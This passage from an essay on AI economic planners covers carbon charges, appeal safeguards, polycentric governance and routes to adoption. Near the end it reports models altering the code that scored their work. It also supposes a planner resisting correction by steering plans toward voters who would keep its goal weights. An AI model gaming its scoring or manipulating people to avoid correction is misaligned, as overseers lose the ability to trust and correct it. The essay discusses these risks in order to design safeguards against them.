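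Governments could avoid most of this danger by attaching charges to goods and emissions rather than to people. Parson himself suspects that similar products made in similar factories do much the same harm, so a uniform charge would lose little accuracy. It would not have to hurt the poor either. For example, if carbon costs €20 a tonne, a household that emits 5 tonnes pays €100 and a richer one that emits 20 pays €400. The government can share the €500 equally without knowing which household is poor, so each gets €250 back and the poorer one gains €150.

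Quantity-setting threatens liberty more directly, because it means telling firms what to produce and might mean telling people where to work. Parson considers this a second reason to reject Quantity Max, but he thinks Pigovian Max resembles a system of sales taxes and could be compatible with a liberal democracy. Colleagues with experience of the Soviet Union told him it would be naive to expect such a system to stay within those bounds. Parson takes the criticism seriously and calls for safeguards. People should be able to get an explanation of a decision, have it independently reviewed, and obtain a correction or compensation if it was wrong. Costs should be proportionate to benefits, and large changes should be gradual.

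### Keeping the ability to say no

Parliament may have the legal power to overrule an AI planner but no workable alternative to its plan. Suppose an AI system allocates nitrogen permits for 15 years. The officials who used to do it retire, universities stop teaching the subject, and farmers invest on the assumption that the system will continue. If parliament then rejects a plan, it may have nothing to put in its place before the spring planting. Knowing this, members might approve plans they dislike.

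This danger is smallest when the planner only advises, provided that ministries keep staff who can write a plan without it. It is greatest when the planner sets quantities, because firms would also lose the habit of finding their own suppliers. When the planner sets prices, firms keep dealing directly with their suppliers. If such a planner failed, the government could freeze its charges at their last values, and firms could keep trading for a while.

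Hospitals practise working without their computers, and a government could practise working without its AI planner. Once a year, officials might run one region for a month using a simple published rule, such as last year's allocation less 3%. The region would probably lose some efficiency, but the country would learn how dependent it had become on the planner, and officials would get some practice at working without it.

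### One decision, from proposal to appeal

O'Neill and colleagues mention citizens' assemblies as one form of public deliberation, but they do not describe the steps between the AI's list of options and the citizens' vote, or what happens to someone who thinks the result is unfair. Suppose a country adopts their design with Parson's safeguards and is considering cutting its annual carbon limit from 100 million to 90 million tonnes.

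**Proposal.** Scientists report that the country's forests are absorbing less carbon than expected. A citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, asks for plans to reach 90 million tonnes. It also lists the effects the planner must report for each plan, such as heating bills, jobs in each region and time spent travelling. The planner may overlook anything missing from this list, so the assembly first asks the public for suggestions.

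The planner finds thousands of workable plans. The assembly asks it for the cheapest, the one that best protects the poorest fifth of households, and the one that changes daily life least. A university team checks these three with a different model. Any group that dislikes all three can submit its own plan, which the planner has to score the same way.

The design of the ballot could decide the result. Suppose 60% of voters want the lower limit but divide equally among the three plans. If the ballot lists the three plans alongside the current limit, each plan gets 20% and the current limit wins with 40%. The country could instead vote first on whether to make the cut and then on how. That would avoid splitting the majority, but people would have to approve a cut before they know who will bear the burden.

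**Law.** The lower limit wins, and parliament writes the chosen plan into law. To avoid a sudden shock, the limit falls by 2 million tonnes a year and reaches 90 million in the fifth year. This lets the country emit 470 million tonnes over the five years instead of the 450 million that an immediate cut would have allowed, so the law must require another 20 million tonnes of cuts later. A regulator staffed by people issues the permits, and the planner has no access to the permit system.

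The regulator gives some free permits to factories that face foreign competition, based on the planner's estimate of how far each one can cut emissions. A brickworks gets too few because its estimate included a switch to electric kilns, which the local power line can't support. The owner asks why and receives the data and the rule behind the figure. She appeals to an independent tribunal, which visits the site and agrees with her. The regulator has kept back permits for 2 million tonnes for such cases, so it can correct the mistake without exceeding the limit or taking permits from another firm. It also checks other factories, because the same faulty assumption may have affected hundreds of them.

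After two years, the assembly compares actual heating bills with the planner's forecasts. If the forecasts were badly wrong, it can ask for new options and another vote.

The planner makes no binding decision in this procedure. It influences the outcome through the options it finds and the forecasts attached to them, which is why the second model and the right to submit rival plans matter so much. The procedure would take months, so citizens could use it for only a few major decisions a year. Officials or the planner would have to settle the rest, and somebody would have to decide which decisions were major.

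### Planning at several levels

*Planning beyond growth* (Durand, Hofferberth and Schmelzer, 2023) relies less on national votes. It proposes two bodies at each level of government. One brings together citizens, scientists, social movements and officials to choose limits and goals. The other draws up alternative plans, carries out the chosen one and adjusts it when conditions change. Lower levels handle everything they can, within binding limits set by higher levels. An AI planner would fit most naturally into the second body, as a tool for preparing and updating plans.

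Local plans can together exceed a national limit. If five regions share a limit of 90 million tonnes and each plans to emit 20 million, they will exceed it by 10 million. A region can choose between better trains and warmer houses, but somebody has to decide how much it may emit. Durand and colleagues leave open how to settle such conflicts and how to enforce the result. In his later paper, Durand assigns arbitration to central institutions.

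That paper also differs on who can overrule whom. Commissions of citizens, regions and economic sectors prepare the scenarios. Parliament chooses one and may amend it, and a constitutional review then checks that the plan respects the country's ecological principles. At the local level, Durand allows for citizens' panels and referendums. The constitutional review would protect long-term limits from a popular plan that breaks them. It would also give the reviewers great power, since Durand accepts that science alone can't determine exactly where the limits lie.

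Durand also worries about the officials, and draws on legal scholars who argue that a state with more power over industry needs organised groups that can challenge it. With an AI planner, those groups would need technical help. A trade union with its own model could check a forecast of job losses and show, for example, that a slower closure would save half the jobs. Without a way to check the forecast, the union could only accept the plan or protest.

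In a 2010 paper on global environmental change, Ostrom extended the idea of dispersed authority by arguing for "polycentric" systems, in which many bodies of different sizes make their own rules and adjust to one another. Cities and regions can then act without waiting for a global treaty, and others can learn from what they try. She also recognised problems, including free riding and pollution that moves to places with weaker rules.

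O'Neill and colleagues cite Ostrom's work to support polycentric governance of AI, not of the whole economy. They want to treat AI as a global commons and regulate the data, energy and computing power it uses. For ecological planning, polycentric governance would suit nitrogen better than carbon. Each river basin could run its own planner within its own limit, and a bad model would damage only one basin. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so somebody has to track the total however many bodies make the rules.

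### Global limits and national governments

Planetary boundaries apply to the whole world, but there is no world government to enforce them. Durand and colleagues want to set limits globally and then divide them among countries, regions and industries. They admit that the relationship between planning and the system of states is an especially hard problem. Each government controls its own tax records and factory inspections, and can exaggerate its needs as a Soviet manager could. Satellites can detect a cleared forest or a large methane leak, but they can't measure what it would cost a steelworks to change its furnaces.

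Suppose one bloc of countries lets an AI planner set its carbon charge and another bloc has no charge. If the charge is €20 a tonne, a product that costs €40 to make and emits 2 tonnes would sell for €80 in the first bloc. Buyers there could import the same product for €40, and the emissions would move abroad. Parson proposes applying the same charge to imports, which would raise the price of the imported product to €80 too. The European Union's carbon border charge, which covers certain imports from 2026, works on a similar principle.

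The planner then needs to know how much the foreign factory emits. If the other bloc won't share the data, the planner has to use an estimate, and a cleaner factory that emits only 1 tonne would pay €20 too much. A border charge also can't stop every indirect effect. When the first bloc burns less oil, the world price falls and the second bloc may burn more. If the first cuts 10 million tonnes and the second adds 3 million, the net cut is only 7 million.

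The gap between the blocs would also create political pressure. Bostrom and colleagues warn of "races to the bottom", in which places with stricter rules on AI lose out to competitors with weaker ones. If the planner made the first bloc richer, the second might rush to copy it without the tribunals and rival models. Firms in the first bloc would lobby for a looser limit if the planner made their exports more expensive. A planner with a fixed limit could keep applying it despite the lobbying, but only until their government changed the planner's instructions.

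Bostrom and colleagues mention two ways to prevent dangerous coordination failures. Governments could gradually strengthen international institutions, or one actor could gain a large enough advantage to stabilise the world if necessary. If ecological planning relied on the second approach, most people would live under limits set by a power they had not chosen.

Even a border charge affects people who had no say in it, such as workers in a foreign brickworks. Durand and colleagues suggest that decisions might have to involve everyone they affect, including people in distant countries and future generations. Somebody would have to represent future generations, but foreign workers can speak for themselves, and the planning bloc could at least give their employers the same right of appeal as its own firms. Bostrom and colleagues propose that everyone exposed to the risks of the transition to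 superintelligence should share in its benefits as compensation. Applied to the border charge, this principle might mean returning some of the revenue to poorer exporting countries.

### Would people accept it?

Survey answers depend heavily on what people think they are giving up. *European Tech Insights* (2021), from IE University in Spain, asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about having fewer members in their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of people in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States were against. But the question combined more AI with fewer politicians, so some people may have said yes mainly because they wanted fewer politicians.

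In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by politicians and AI together. Participants considered politicians acting alone the most open to citizens' influence. They rated the joint arrangement as highly as politicians alone for the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

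These results favour a planner that gives advice, but both studies predate ChatGPT, and people's opinions may have changed since they began using such systems. Participants in the two studies also didn't have to live with the decisions. In the investment game, most players voted for the AI's rule after trying it, but only small sums were at stake. People who accept AI advice on the EU budget might feel differently about advice that raises their heating bills.

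People can accept a planner without giving informed consent. They might trust it because its forecasts have been accurate, or because they can't understand its forecasts. An appeal system helps to distinguish these cases. If people never appeal, either the decisions are good or nobody knows how to challenge them, and checking a few hundred randomly chosen decisions would show which.

### Planners that have to accept correction

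All these safeguards assume that an AI system will stay within the authority people give it. METR found that advanced models had altered the code that scored their work, which is a reason not to take this for granted. A company that found in testing that a new model exceeded its authority could delay the release. But a government that already depended on a planner to allocate fuel or food might be unable to switch it off while engineers fixed the problem.

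A planner might also resist correction even if nobody programmed it to. Suppose its score depends partly on wheat production over the next 30 years. If citizens later gave wheat less weight, the planner would do worse by its present score. A system that looked far enough ahead might therefore favour plans that created more wheat farmers, who would vote to keep the weight high. Its designers could remove much of this incentive by counting only the results up to the next review. But the planner would then ignore later damage, and concern for the distant future was one of the main reasons to delegate to it. Firm ecological limits could help protect the future even if the score covered only a few years.

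Restricting what the planner can do is more dependable than trusting it to have the right goals. An advisory planner has to read data and write plans, but it doesn't need to issue permits, adjust sensors or send messages to voters. A planner that sets prices needs more access, but its software could still reject any change of more than, say, €2 a tonne per month unless an official approved it. A planner that sets quantities for thousands of firms would be the hardest to restrict, since a harmful instruction might look much like a routine one.

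### How such a planner might come about

Parson thinks a country is unlikely to adopt a planner openly and all at once, which he compares to switching the side of the road people drive on, but on a much larger scale. Voters would want proof that the system worked, but getting it would take years of testing that somebody would first have to approve. Firms that profit from pollution or market power would oppose even the tests, and Parson suspects that only a severe economic crisis would weaken them enough for adoption to happen. Such a crisis would also leave little time for the gradual changes he recommends, which could make adoption more dangerous.

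His second route starts small. A government could try the system in state-owned companies or in its own purchasing, or a fairly self-contained community could volunteer. Parson also suggests limiting it to large firms, the most polluting industries or finance. His "Capital Max" would adjust what companies pay to raise money, so a clean cement plant might borrow more cheaply than a dirty one. Small trials let people find mistakes and leave if they want to. But the group has to be large enough for its members to do much of their trade with each other, and results from a volunteer community may not hold for people who did not want to join.

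In the third route, private companies build most of the system for their own purposes. A few firms come to plan so much of the economy that the public finds their power intolerable, and a government takes over their software and data. Parson warns that such a takeover could be violent. The software might also be unsuitable, because a system built to predict purchases doesn't need to measure wellbeing or damage to rivers. Companies might also use their growing capabilities to entrench themselves before a government takes over. He therefore wants governments to invest early in AI designed for public purposes. O'Neill and colleagues go further, suggesting that the core AI laboratories become collectively owned non-profit bodies, or that an international institution modelled on the physics laboratory CERN develop AI.

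A planner could also emerge without a takeover or a vote. A finance ministry might use AI to forecast fuel tax revenue, then to recommend the rate, and later to adjust it automatically within a narrow range. The environment ministry might do the same with nitrogen permits, and the two systems might begin to share data. Each step would look like ordinary administration. A planner that grew this way would have real authority long before it had an official title, the reverse of what happened with Albania's virtual minister.

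Gradual growth lets officials correct each system while it is still small, but nobody ever asks the public about the combined system. A government could address this by publishing a list of every economic decision it has delegated to software, with the name of the official who can reverse it and the date the delegation expires. Parliament would then have to renew each delegation, and citizens could see how much planning the government had already handed to software.
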